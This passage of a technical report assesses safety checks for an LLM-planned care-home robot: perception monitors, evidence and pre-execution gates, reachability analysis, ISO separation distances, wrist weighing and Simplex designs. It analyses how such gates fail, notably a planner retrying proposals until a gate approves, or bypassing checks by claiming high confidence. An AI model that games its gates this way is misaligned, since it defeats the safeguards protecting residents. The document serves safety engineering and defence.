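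A detector is most reliable on images that resemble its training data. A monitor for unfamiliar input scores how far each new image departs from that data and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. One common version uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images. It rebuilds familiar images well and strange ones badly, so the rebuilding error serves as the score. Other monitors use the detector's internal values, or run the detector several times with random parts switched off and measure how much its outputs vary.

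*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of these monitors, stresses that unfamiliar input is different from wrong output. The best classifier it lists for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, is wrong on about 9% of test images, even though they are the kind it was trained on. A side view of an opaque mug is also familiar, so the monitor would probably let the false "empty" through. It might also reject an image of mugs on a Christmas tablecloth, even though the detector finds every mug.

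The detector's own confidence is a poor substitute. A classifier scales its scores to add up to one, but this doesn't make them real probabilities, and they are often too high, so the 0.93 beside mug 2 is weak evidence. Checking for consistency over time can expose an object that flickers in and out of the list, but it would not flag mug 2, which is labeled "empty" in every image.

These monitors are better suited to some of the camera faults in the FMEA worksheet, such as steam on the lens or low sun, but the evidence is mixed even for those. Ferreira and colleagues report that several monitors did poorly in an earlier comparison, despite good results in the papers that introduced them. False alarms are another problem. Researchers often set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of valid inputs. At that setting, a robot that checks 100 valid inputs while clearing a table would get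 about five false alarms.

### Disagreement between sensors

A second sensor gives the monitor something to compare. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, built such a monitor for Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, and tried it in a simulator. Apollo makes separate lists of obstacles from a camera, a radar and a LiDAR (a laser scanner), then fuses them into a fourth list. The monitor compares all six pairs of lists in three ways, which makes 18 tests:

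- The detection test fails if the two lists contain different numbers of obstacles in the area that both sensors cover.
- The position test fails if two matched obstacles are at least 2.5 metres apart.
- The classification test fails if two matched obstacles have different labels.

The monitor correctly judged whether something was wrong in 89% of 165 test samples when it used the simplest rule, which raises an alarm if any test fails. Identifying the faults was harder. With the method that Antonante and colleagues favour for this, 85% of the faults reported were really present, but the method found only 67% of those present. Nearly all the methods ran in under 4 milliseconds, so computing time is no obstacle.

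The tests can miss errors even when the sensors differ. If one sensor misses a mug but falsely detects another from a reflection, the counts still match, and only the position test can catch the error. Three of the six pairs also compare a sensor with the fused list, which Apollo builds partly from that sensor.

The more serious limit is that the monitor can fail to raise an alarm when every sensor with a view of an object misses it. In one simulation, a car approached a deer that the radar detected and the camera didn't, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. Antonante and colleagues calculated that the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car got closer, the deer left the radar's field of view. For a few metres it was in view of both the camera and the LiDAR, but both missed it. Their object lists therefore matched, so every test passed and the alarm stopped.

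The care-home robot's head camera supplies colour and depth, which an engineer could compare in the same way. A clear glass might show up in the colour image but give a poor depth reading, so this check could catch one of the worksheet's errors. It can't reveal the hidden hand, because the teapot blocks the hand in both images.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that other sensors can mainly check geometry, such as whether something is there, and that simple sensor signals can't adequately check a pure classification. This is true of telling a mug from a sugar bowl, but simple signals can check some of the states that matter here, since a full mug is heavier than an empty one and a lit hob is hot.

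### When two checks miss the same errors

A common cause is a single condition that defeats two protections at once. The teapot is one example, and glare on a camera that two checks share is another. Common causes can invalidate a calculation that looks very reassuring.

Suppose each of two checks misses 1% of the false entries it examines. The chance that a false entry passes both is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

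If the checks are independent, the second factor is still 1%, and 0.01% of false entries pass both. If the second check misses half of what the first misses, the second factor is 50% and the result is 0.5%, which is 50 times more. The individual miss rates don't reveal the difference:

| Of 100,000 false entries | First check misses | Second check misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
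| Second misses half of what the first misses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

Improving the second check may not help either. In the second row, the first check catches 500 of the false entries that the second check misses. If the second check caught those 500 too, its miss rate would halve, but 500 other false entries would still pass both checks.

The team therefore has to test the second check on errors that the first one missed. The second check must catch all 300 of 300 such errors for the team to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 1% of them. Since the first check misses only one false entry in 100, the team would need about 30,000 false entries to collect 300 misses. Few teams will have that many, so in practice they have to argue for independence mostly from the design, by showing that the two checks use different sensors, measure different physical quantities, and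 share no software.

### Evidence before each stage

*PIER* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes a gate that requires named evidence before each stage of a robot's task. An informal trial prompted this work. In it, a visual rule let the robot continue in all three images where something almost hid the target. Detection confidence was 0.938 in one of those images, higher than the 0.898 in a clear view. The raw data is missing, so the trial can only illustrate this kind of mistake.

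At each stage, PIER receives a record with a time stamp, identifiers for the sensor readings, a visual confidence, a score for contact between gripper and object, a score for slipping, and an overload flag. It then applies fixed rules:

1. If the overload flag is set, stop.
2. If visual confidence is at least 0.70, contact at least 0.65 and slip at most 0.35, proceed.
3. If any of these values is missing or fails its limit, observe again, but only once per stage.
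4. If the second observation also fails, stop.

PIER passed all 1,600 cases in a grid of possible inputs, which shows that the software follows its own rules. Li and colleagues then tested it on 1,200 artificial cases. In half of them the robot should have proceeded, and in the other half it should not have, because the gripper had no contact or the object was slipping. Each cell shows how often the gate wrongly proceeded and how often it wrongly refused, out of 120 each:

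| Condition | One observation | Second observation allowed | Second observation and 100-millisecond age limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scores | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Random noise | 5 / 57 | 7 / 18 | 7 / 18 |
| Touch readings sometimes missing | 0 / 42 | 0 / 18 | 0 / 18 |
| Old, reassuring scores | 120 / 0 | 120 / 0 | 0 / 120 |
| Fresh, falsely reassuring scores | 120 / 0 | 120 / 0 | 120 / 0 |

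A gate that used only the visual score wrongly proceeded in all 120 invalid cases, even with clean scores, because that score didn't depend on contact or slip. Adding touch sensing eliminated these errors. The benefit comes from touch sensing rather than the rules, which Li and colleagues reproduced exactly with an ordinary logical expression.

Allowing a second observation lets more invalid cases pass than the small counts suggest. Based on the noise settings, a single observation wrongly passes about 2.7% of invalid cases, and allowing a second raises this to about 5.3% but reduces wrongful refusals from about 42% to 17%. This calculation assumes that the noise is independent between observations, which isn't true of a second look at mug 2 from the same place.

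The last two rows of the table are less informative than they seem, because the gate received the same scores 120 times. They do show two weaknesses in the rules. The age limit stops the robot from relying on an old hob entry, but it refuses every old entry, whether true or false. When the scores are fresh but wrong, the gate always lets the robot proceed.

For the care-home robot, whether the gate prevents the spill depends on which evidence the designers require. If "turn over mug 2" requires only a visual confidence of 0.70, the false "empty" reading passes, because its confidence is 0.93. If the action also requires the weight measured at the wrist to be no more than that of an empty mug, the gate blocks it. PIER has not yet been tested on a physical task. Li and colleagues report two attempts to qualify a real arm for a 5-millimetre movement, and both ended in a stop.

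### A gate for the command and the plan

SafeGate, the system in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, checks first the carer's command and then the plan. A language model looks for hazards in a matrix of 12 cells, formed by crossing three levels of information with four kinds of hazard. For "clear the table", the cells might contain:

| Information used | Physical | Psychological | Operational | Consequential |
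|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command only | Mugs may hold hot drinks | Losing a cup can upset its owner | Wet mugs are hard to grip | Dishes may end up somewhere unsafe |
| Command and scene | Residents sit within reach | A resident is asleep at the table | The teapot blocks part of the view | The rack stands beside a hob |
| Command, scene and person served | Frail skin scalds easily | A resident with dementia may be frightened | A deaf resident won't hear a warning | A resident with poor sight may touch the hob later |

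SafeGate matches each hazard to a human-written template that lists the conditions for preventing it. Ordinary software then rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented. It defers to a person if a hazard has no template, critical information is missing, the model's assessment of a critical hazard is uncertain, or it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented. Otherwise it authorises the command.

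An authorised command receives a task safety contract with three kinds of condition. An *invariant* must hold throughout the task, such as never tilting a hot drink near a person. A *guard* must hold before a particular action, such as a mug being empty before the robot turns it over. An *abort condition*, such as someone coming too close, halts the robot. Before the robot moves, SafeGate simulates the plan step by step, updating where objects are, which are hot and what is switched on, and checks the contract after each step. It checks again while the robot works, using current scene data, and any halt is final.

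In the main test, SafeGate authorised none of 100 unsafe commands and 77 of 83 safe ones. Two older systems, SELP and RoboGuard, authorised 26 and 39 of the unsafe commands. GPT-4o with a suitable prompt also authorised no unsafe commands, but it authorised only 43 of the safe ones. Zero in 100 puts an upper bound of about 3% on the true rate of authorising unsafe commands of this kind.

SafeGate's result is weaker for ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask a person. The published percentages imply 46 such commands, and SafeGate asked in 13 of them, while GPT-4o asked in 42. SafeGate also blocked all 30 tasks in a household simulator, but every task was hazardous, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored the same.

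None of these tests included a false scene description. If the description wrongly lists mug 2 as empty, the guard "the mug is empty" holds when the plan is checked, and it holds again at runtime unless perception has corrected the entry. SafeGate therefore approves nearly every mistake of this kind that perception passes to it, so the second factor in the formula for two checks is close to 100%. If the same language model writes both the plan and the hazard analysis, the two can share gaps in knowledge as well as false data.

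SafeGate can still detect that a fact is *missing*. The scene description has no field for the hob's temperature, so the model may flag the temperature as a critical unknown, and the robot would then ask a carer. SafeGate's contracts could also require better evidence. Replacing the guard "the mug is empty" with "the wrist sensor has weighed this mug and found it empty" would stop the spill.

### Reachability of the motion

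The motion command is the last point at which to intervene before the robot moves. Reachability analysis calculates every position the robot could reach during a planned movement, allowing for noise and for uncertainty about how the robot responds. If none of these positions contains an obstacle, the movement can't cause a collision, provided the analysis's assumptions hold.

In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) applied this to small wheeled robots whose speeds and turns GPT-4o chooses directly, a few steps ahead. They recorded 600 steps of driving in an empty space to learn how the robot responds. For each new plan, the software calculates the reachable sets and checks whether they overlap any obstacles. If they do, it adjusts the speeds and turns and checks again. If it finds no safe version in time,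 the robot uses its previous safe plan, which ends in a stop.

In simulation, one check took 0.04 seconds with three obstacles and a three-step plan, and 0.22 seconds with five obstacles and a ten-step plan. Hafez and colleagues report no collisions in the simulations, and a small real car reached its goal without hitting the boxes in its way. They don't give the number of runs, so the main support for the method is its mathematical proof.

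The proof assumes that obstacles stand still and that the robot senses all of them instantly. A resident's hand meets neither condition. At 25 cm per second, the care-home robot's arm would travel more than 5 cm during a 0.22-second check, and the hand could move too. Other researchers have extended reachability analysis to moving obstacles, but it still works only if the hand is included in its input.

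Whether this check is independent of the scene description depends on where its list of obstacles comes from. If the designers take the list from a scene description that omits the hand, the software will certify a path straight through the hand. A separate sensor over the table could detect the hand and add it to the list. The guarantee covers only where the robot can go, so neither arrangement prevents the robot from turning over a full mug of tea it is holding, which involves no collision.

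### Replacing the planner

Robot makers will want to replace the language model every few months without repeating the whole safety analysis. That seems reasonable if the same gate must still approve every action. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026, draft version 0.5) works out when this reasoning holds.

A common way to certify a gate is to test it one proposal at a time and show, say, that it wrongly approves a dangerous action no more than 5% of the time. This breaks down when the planner can try again. Take a table with ten full mugs and a planner that proposes to turn over one after another until the gate approves. If the gate's errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is:

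1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 = 40%

If the gate wrongly accepts each mug with a 5% chance and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly accepts at least one of 50 mugs is 92%. Repeated proposals are enough to cause this, even without a malicious planner. If the errors are the same for every mug, retrying adds no risk, while in the worst case ten mugs raise the chance to ten times 5%, or 50%. The certified 5% therefore holds only if the planner proposes once. Switching to a model that retries more often can make the robot more dangerous even if the gate is unchanged.

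Wan and colleagues propose to certify a set of actions instead. Before each decision, the gate lists every action it would allow, and the 5% limit applies to the chance that the list contains any dangerous action. The planner can then retry any number of times, because it can only choose from the list. To meet that limit with ten full mugs, the gate would have to wrongly approve each one no more than 0.5% of the time.

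They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient to limit the chance of executing an action outside the safe set, whatever the planner does. To limit actual harm, the designers must also provide a verified fallback for when the list is empty and give the planner no other route to the motors, such as a rule that skips the check when the planner reports high confidence. The risks still add up over successive decisions, so at 0.01% per decision, 100 decisions can contribute up to 1%.

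The state estimate also has to be reliable with every planner. A new planner may send the robot to different tables or make it view mugs from other angles, where the old error rates may not apply. A scene description can also be wrong often even when each entry is usually right. If 13 entries are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all 13 are right only 51% of the time.

The draft's second result concerns states that look alike. Let α be the chance that the gate allows an action in the state where it is dangerous, β the chance that it refuses the same action where it is safe, and δ the difference between what the robot senses in the two states, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). Then:

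α + β + δ ≥ 1

From the side, a full opaque mug looks the same as an empty one, so δ is 0. A gate that approves 90% of the empty mugs will therefore also approve 90% of the full ones. If the camera detects a faint clue, such as steam, and δ rises to 0.2, the gate will still approve at least 70% of the full mugs. These limits apply to any rule or model that uses the same observations.

The designers can prevent the confusion by using glass mugs. They can also have the robot choose an action that is safe in both states, such as leaving the mug upright, or hand over to the fallback. The robot can also make another observation, such as lifting the mug to weigh it, which raises δ, probably to nearly 1 if the mugs are all of one type.

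The draft contains no experiments, and other researchers may still find errors in it, but the retry arithmetic is easy to verify and the proof of the second result is only a few lines long. A more practical limit is that the theory covers only a single gate in front of the motors, so a robot with separate gates for stages, plans and motion would need a new calculation.

### Which checks count as protection

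Applied to the three errors in the dining room, the checks differ mainly in what information they receive:

| Check | Full mug listed as empty | Hand not listed | Hob entry 12 minutes old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor for unfamiliar input | Unlikely to catch it | Might catch an unusual sleeve | No |
| Comparison of colour and depth | No | Only if one of them picks up the hand | No |
| PIER with camera evidence | No | No | Yes, with an age limit and a true time stamp |
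| PIER with wrist weight as well | Yes | No | Yes, on the same conditions |
| SafeGate with the original scene description | No | No | Only if it asks about the temperature |
| Reachability with obstacles from the scene description | No | No | No |
| Reachability with obstacles from a separate sensor | No | Yes, if the arm can stop in time | No |

All of these checks are worth having because they can reduce the number of dangerous commands. SafeGate blocks commands that are dangerous even when the scene description is right, and monitors catch some bad images. But the designers can't multiply the checks' miss rates together, or use the checks to argue that the safety function protecting against scalds can be less reliable.

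A check counts as protection against a wrong belief only if it still works when the scene description is false and the designers know how often it fails. Only the weighing rule and the separate sensor over the table meet the first condition, and neither meets the second yet. The wrist sensor was fitted to help the gripper, and nobody has shown that the sensor, the software that reads it and the command that stops the arm are together reliable enough for performance level d.

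## Safety functions that do not depend on the scene description

The weighing rule and the separate sensor over the table both follow a general rule for placing protection: *where a wrong belief can cause serious harm, something that does not use that belief must be able to prevent the harm in time.*

A safety function that does not depend on the scene description cannot use the entry "mug 2: empty" or the same side view of the mug. A wrist sensor that only reports the weight to the planner is not enough either, because the planner may not act on the report. A carer at the far end of the room can see the tea and may have a stop button, but may not press it in time, because a mug of tea pours out in about a second.

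The protection can also be outside the robot. A timer that cuts the power to an unattended hob prevents a fire whatever the scene description contains. The rule covers only serious harm, so errors such as misidentifying a spoon do not need an independent check.

### What level d demands

The risk graph in ISO 13849-1 gave level d for the function that keeps hot tea away from residents, or e if they often sit within reach. The standard ties each level to how often the function may fail in a way that leaves people unprotected:

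| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 |
| b | 3 to 10 |
| c | 1 to 3 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 |

If a detector misjudges the fill level of one mug in 1,000 and the robot handles 10 mugs an hour, the detector makes 0.01 errors an hour, which is 10,000 times the limit for level d.

The comparison shows only scale. The limit applies to random hardware failures, such as a relay whose contacts weld together, and engineers check it using the failure rates of the parts. Misreading an opaque mug isn't a hardware failure, so a detector 10,000 times better would not reach level d through that improvement alone. The standard's separate requirements for avoiding design and software mistakes are hard to apply to a network whose specification is a set of images.

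Testing can hardly fill the gap. By the 3/*n* rule used for the planner tests, a team would need about 3 million error-free hours to support an error rate below one per million hours. That is 30 million mugs, or about 340 years of nonstop operation by one robot.

The level applies to the whole chain from sensor to motor. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a case where only part of the chain is ready. The sensors and the safety controller use components capable of level e, and engineers can assess them with established methods. The paper claims no dangerous-failure rate for the robot's own response to the stop signal, because its stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride. The care-home robot's wrist sensor is similarly only the first part of a safety function.

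### How much distance the robot needs

Speed and separation monitoring prevents contact by slowing or stopping a robot before a person can reach it. A laser scanner often monitors two nested fields, as *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes. The robot stops when someone enters the inner, protective field. When someone is in the outer, warning field, the robot's permitted speed rises linearly from zero when they are at the inner edge to normal when they are at the outer edge.

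The designers need to know how close a person may come before the robot can no longer stop in time. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) lists the terms of this protective separation distance from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people:

*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*

Here *v*ₕ and *v*ᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, *T*ᵣ is the reaction time, *T*ₛ is the stopping time and *S*ₛ is the distance the robot covers while braking. *C* allows for how far a body part can enter the field before the sensor detects it, and *Z* combines the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot.

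Suppose a person walks towards the care-home robot at 1.6 metres per second while its base drives at 0.5. The base takes 0.3 seconds to brake evenly to a stop, and the allowances add up to 0.2 metres:

| Part of the distance | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.25 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 0.64 m | 0.88 m |
| Robot drives on while it reacts | 0.05 m | 0.125 m |
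| Robot brakes | 0.075 m | 0.075 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 0.97 m | 1.28 m |

Most of the distance comes from the person's movement. The slower reaction adds about 32 centimetres because the person and the robot approach each other at 2.1 metres per second for another 0.15 seconds. A designer who replaces the scanner with slower perception software therefore has to leave more space around the robot.

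In 2025 ISO moved most of the specification's requirements into part 2 of ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new editions and reports that the annexes now include instructions for calculating separation distances. The terms above come from the older specification, so a designer has to check them against the 2025 text before using the result.

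The care-home distance depends heavily on the assumed speed of the person. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* uses 0.8 metres per second because its workspace is small. The same assumption would cut the distance from 0.97 to about 0.65 metres. Carers in the home hurry, so the shorter distance may be unsafe even though many residents walk slowly.

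According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective sensors, sets a higher speed of 2.0 metres per second for a reaching hand. The trade publication Drives and Controls reports that the standard's 2024 edition also covers dynamic separation distances. Using 2.0 instead of 1.6 increases the care-home distance to about 1.13 metres. A resident drinking tea has a hand much closer than that to the mug, so an arm that kept this distance could never clear an occupied table.

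The required distance also changes as the robot ages. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which the reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds, braking weakens to 1.2 metres per second squared and the allowance for sensing errors grows by 10 centimetres. The required distance rises by 0.956 metres to about 2.86 metres, and the weaker brakes account for 0.70 metres of the increase. A person standing 2 metres away, previously far enough from the robot, is now 0.86 metres too close. A heavy rack of mugs or a wet floor could have a similar effect on the care-home robot, so the designers should measure its stopping distance under the worst load and on the worst floor.

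A fixed stopping distance slows the robot's work. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to control a robot arm near a moving person. The standard method calculates the highest speed from which the arm can still stop in time. With the paper's settings, the arm may move towards a person at up to 1.4 metres per second from 2 metres away, 0.56 from 1 metre, and about 0.01 from half a metre. In a simulation of 15,000 seconds, an arm under this rule completed 41 laps of its task. Another controller, which could leave its path to avoid the person, completed 994.

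An arm that leaves the path may hit something else or, in the dining room, swing a full mug around. Like the reachability check, the speed limit protects only people whom the sensors detect. In the experiments of Parma and colleagues, software located the person's joints in camera images, and radar provided a second check on position.

### What the existing protection leaves

The care-home robot's scanner and force limit do not use the scene description, but they help with only one of the three wrong beliefs in the dining room:

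| Wrong belief | Existing protection | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| No hand beside mug 2 | Force limit on the arm | A bruise, or a scald if the arm knocks the mug over |
| Mug 2 is empty | None | The robot pours hot tea on a resident |
| The hob is off | None | The tray melts or catches fire |

The force limit has to be set carefully even for the hand. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the 2025 edition sets pressure and force limits for 29 body regions and distinguishes impact, after which the body part can recoil, from clamping, when it can't. The gripper can clamp a hand against the tabletop. The standard requires these forces to be measured. The care-home designers would also have to allow for fragile skin, because the standard is for industrial workplaces.

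A force limit that still lets the arm work will not protect people from spilled tea. The arm needs about 6 newtons to lift a full mug, but a push of only 2 or 3 newtons can slide it or tip it over. The arm can also turn the mug over deliberately without touching a person, so a limit on contact force would not prevent that spill.

### Weighing the mug at the wrist

To use the wrist sensor, the designers have to choose a weight above which the robot may not turn a mug over.

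Suppose the home has only one model of mug, whose empty weight varies from 345 to 355 grams, and the sensor can be wrong by 15 grams in either direction. The heaviest empty mug may read 370 grams, so the designers set the limit there. The lightest mug with 40 grams of tea reads at least 345 + 40 − 15 = 370 grams. Any more tea takes the reading over the limit, so the robot can turn over a mug holding at most about 40 millilitres of tea, less than three tablespoons.

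In general, let *h* and *l* be the weights of the heaviest and lightest empty mugs, and let *e* be the largest sensor error. If the robot has to accept every empty mug, it can reliably reject only amounts of tea greater than:

(*h* − *l*) + 2*e*

This becomes useless when residents bring their own mugs. If the empty mugs weigh between 250 and 450 grams, the result is 230 grams, which is almost a full mug of tea. A 250-gram mug holding 150 grams of tea weighs 400 grams, less than the heaviest empty mug. If the limit were low enough to detect tea in the lightest mug, the robot would leave most of the heavier empty mugs on the table.

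A care home can use identical mugs so that the empty weight is always the same. Storing and subtracting a separate weight for each mug would depend on the scene description, which the robot uses to identify the mug it is holding. If perception swapped the labels of a light and a heavy mug, the robot would subtract the wrong weight. Identical mugs also cost much less than a new sensor.

The check must also wait until the gripper holds the mug's full weight. If the mug still rests partly on the table or on a resident's fingers, the wrist sensor reads too low, and the robot could mistake a mug with tea in it for an empty one. Before each grasp, the robot should confirm that the sensor reads zero with the gripper empty. It could also compare the wrist reading with the loads measured at the arm joints. Those measurements are probably too imprecise to detect 40 grams of tea, but they could reveal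 a dead wrist sensor.

The safest form of the rule uses only the load and the joint angles: *the gripper must not tilt more than a few degrees while the wrist carries more than the limit.* It covers a teapot, a bowl of soup and a mug with the wrong label, and it works equally well on a robot with a vision-language-action model and no scene description. When the arm reaches the maximum permitted angle, it has to hold the mug there or return it upright, because cutting the power might let the arm droop and spill the contents. Hartmann and colleagues report that the new edition of ISO 10218 requires industrial arms to stay in a safe position after a power failure, and a care robot must do the same.

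### Lids, a missing skill and a carer's confirmation

The designers don't have to rely on a sensor. Three simpler measures also prevent scalds without using the scene description:

| Measure | What it prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lidded cups | Most of the tea escaping, even after a knock | Lids that residents take off or fit badly; leaks through the drinking hole |
| No skill for turning mugs over | The robot pouring out tea on purpose | Knocks and splashes; a carer has to fill the rack |
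| A carer confirms that each mug is empty | Pouring, if the carer looks inside | Confirmations given from habit |

Lids are the only measure in the table that also helps when the arm knocks a mug, but residents may not like them, and someone has to check that the lid holds when the cup is upside down. If the robot uses its camera to decide whether a cup has a lid, the protection depends on perception again.

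Removing the pouring skill is the strongest option because it leaves no decision about pouring to get wrong. The robot carries the mugs upright to the counter and a carer empties them. Deleting the skill's name from the planner's list is not enough if the planner can write its own motion programs or if a single network drives the arm, so the joint controllers have to limit the wrist's angle. The same option works for the hob if the designers ban the gripper from the space above it and store the hob's position as fixed data instead of taking it from the camera.

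Human confirmation can help because a person can see into the mug, but the carer has to look at the mug itself, not at a screen that already displays "mug 2: empty". If the detector is wrong about one mug in 1,000 and the robot handles 10 an hour, the carer will give about 1,000 confirmations, over 100 hours, for each detector error. Few people keep looking carefully for that long. Confirmation may still be worthwhile for rare jobs, such as moving a pan, but it can't support a safety claim for every mug.

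Removing the skill is the best choice for a first version of the robot. This makes the robot somewhat less convenient but requires no failure data. The maker could restore the skill later for homes with identical mugs, after showing that the weighing function meets level d.

### Simplex and its successors

The Simplex architecture is a general design for using a controller that engineers can't verify. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe its three parts in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*: a high-performance controller that does the work, a simple safe controller that can halt the machine or keep it stable, and a safety monitor that switches between them.

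Nesti and colleagues run the neural network and the safety software on one chip, where a thin software layer separates their memory and computing time. A crash, delay or cyberattack on the neural network's side then shouldn't stop the safe controller. They tested this design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover. Because both sides share the chip, one hardware failure could still stop both.

Simplex in this form protects against bad decisions, but whether it also protects against bad perception depends on the monitor's inputs. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for machines that use language models and other large networks in their research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. Perception builds a "symbolic world model" of objects and relations, which is essentially a scene description, and runtime monitoring uses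 those objects. They warn against treating this model as "unquestionable ground truth" and propose that perception report "unknown" when it is unsure. That is sensible, but perception reported with high confidence that mug 2 was empty, so a monitor using the same facts would approve the mistake, as SafeGate does.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to perception. It examined four fatal crashes of partly automated cars, each with a public investigation report. In three, the car had failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a barrier in its path. In the fourth, it had ignored a pedestrian after repeatedly reclassifying her.

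Their safety layer therefore checks only whether something is there. They show that a car can avoid every obstacle if it knows the total space that obstacles occupy, so it doesn't need to tell a truck from a wall. This lets them replace the neural network with a geometric method that groups laser-scanner points into objects. Engineers can analyse that method and prove that it detects every obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* whenever:

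*y* ≥ *ax* + *b*

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the scanner and the software. The distance at which detection is certain and the strength of the brakes determine the highest speed at which the car can always stop. If the neural network misses an obstacle that the safety layer has found, the safety layer brakes.

A sensor over the dining table could work in a similar way. With invented values of 0.01 for *a* and 1 centimetre for *b*, it would be certain to detect a hand 3 centimetres high from up to 2 metres away, even in a patterned sleeve. But unlike a car, which should touch nothing, the arm has to touch mugs, so a safety layer that stopped it for every object would never let it clear the table. If the safety layer relies on the camera software to identify mugs, a hand mislabelled as a mug loses its protection. A safer compromise is to let the arm come close to any object, but only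 slowly and with a low force limit.

A geometric detector can prevent collisions without identifying objects, but it cannot distinguish a full mug from an empty one because both occupy the same space. For the tea, weighing the mug replaces the geometric detector.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the excessive caution of the earlier design, which may brake for objects beside the road, by passing information both ways between the neural network and the safety layer. The safety layer can send the locations of detected obstacles to the planner, so that the planner can steer around them. The network can send lane positions to the safety layer, so that the vehicle only releases the throttle, rather than braking, for an object in the next lane.

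Using a learned component to inform a safety function normally defeats the safety function's purpose. Bansal and colleagues allow it only if the learned output comes from a function that is independent of the one being protected, meaning that neither feeds into the other. They prove that the safety layer must not use anything upstream of the obstacle detector, such as shared image processing, because one fault could then cause errors in both. They exclude downstream functions because these would create a loop that their proof doesn't cover.

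They tested the design in a driving simulator, with 10 runs for each case. The neural network was made blind to a parked obstacle by replaying its actions from an empty road:

| Controller | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes finished, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

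In a second simulator, the planner could respond to the safety layer's warnings. It steered around the obstacle and finished 29 of 39 routes. Nobody has yet tested both directions of communication in one system.

No collisions in 10 runs would by themselves allow a true rate of up to 26%, so the safety claim rests on the proof. The proof assumes that obstacles stand still, that the sensors work and that the lane detection is right. If lane and obstacle detection fail together, the new design is riskier than its predecessor. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane error causes an accident, *f*₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the chance that a lane error misleads the safety layer:

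| Design | Chance of an accident if both fail | With *f*₁ = 0.2, *f*₂ = 0.9, *f*₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃(1 − *f*₁) | 56% |
| Neural network alone | *f*₁ + *f*₂(1 − *f*₁) | 92% |

The values are only an example, but they show that the extra risk can be more than "marginal", the paper's word for it. The guarantee from Bansal and colleagues does not cover this double failure, which may not be so rare. In their test, one network finds both lanes and obstacles from the same camera images and laser scans. If the two outputs share early stages of that network, a single bad input could cause both errors, a situation their rule about upstream functions is meant to exclude.

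### Learned perception inside the safety function

A more radical approach is to make the learned detector part of the safety function and run it twice. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for an industrial arm. Two identical small computers each process camera images, detect people and decide whether the arm must slow down or stop. Each also monitors the other's voltage and regular status signals. A language model helps engineers turn the text of ISO 13849-1 into formulas during design but makes no decisions while the robot is running.

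Over 10,000 cycles in three scenes, the delay from camera to safety signal averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds and never exceeded 58. The system detected a frozen neural processor in 2 milliseconds and a voltage drop in 38. It took about 2 seconds to detect a sensor fault because the designers set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres in that time, so the other channel must have a working view of the person.

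Two channels protect against one computer breaking down, but not against the detector failing to recognise a person, because both computers run the same kind of detector and are likely to miss the same people. Huang and colleagues don't report the rate of missed people, the most important figure here. They claim "a practical implementation path" to level d, not certification. The 10,000 cycles would take only about six minutes if run one after another, so the 58 milliseconds is the longest delay they measured, not a proven maximum.

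Their distance formula has a more basic weakness, which is that it leaves out most of the distance a person walks while the robot brakes. It multiplies the approach speed by the signal delay and adds 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. For the care-home base, that gives 2.1 × 0.058 + 1.5 × 0.075, or about 23 centimetres. The separation formula gives about 68 centimetres for the same delay, even without the allowances. A person walks 48 centimetres during the 0.3 seconds of braking, and the extra half of the braking distance covers less than 4 centimetres of that.

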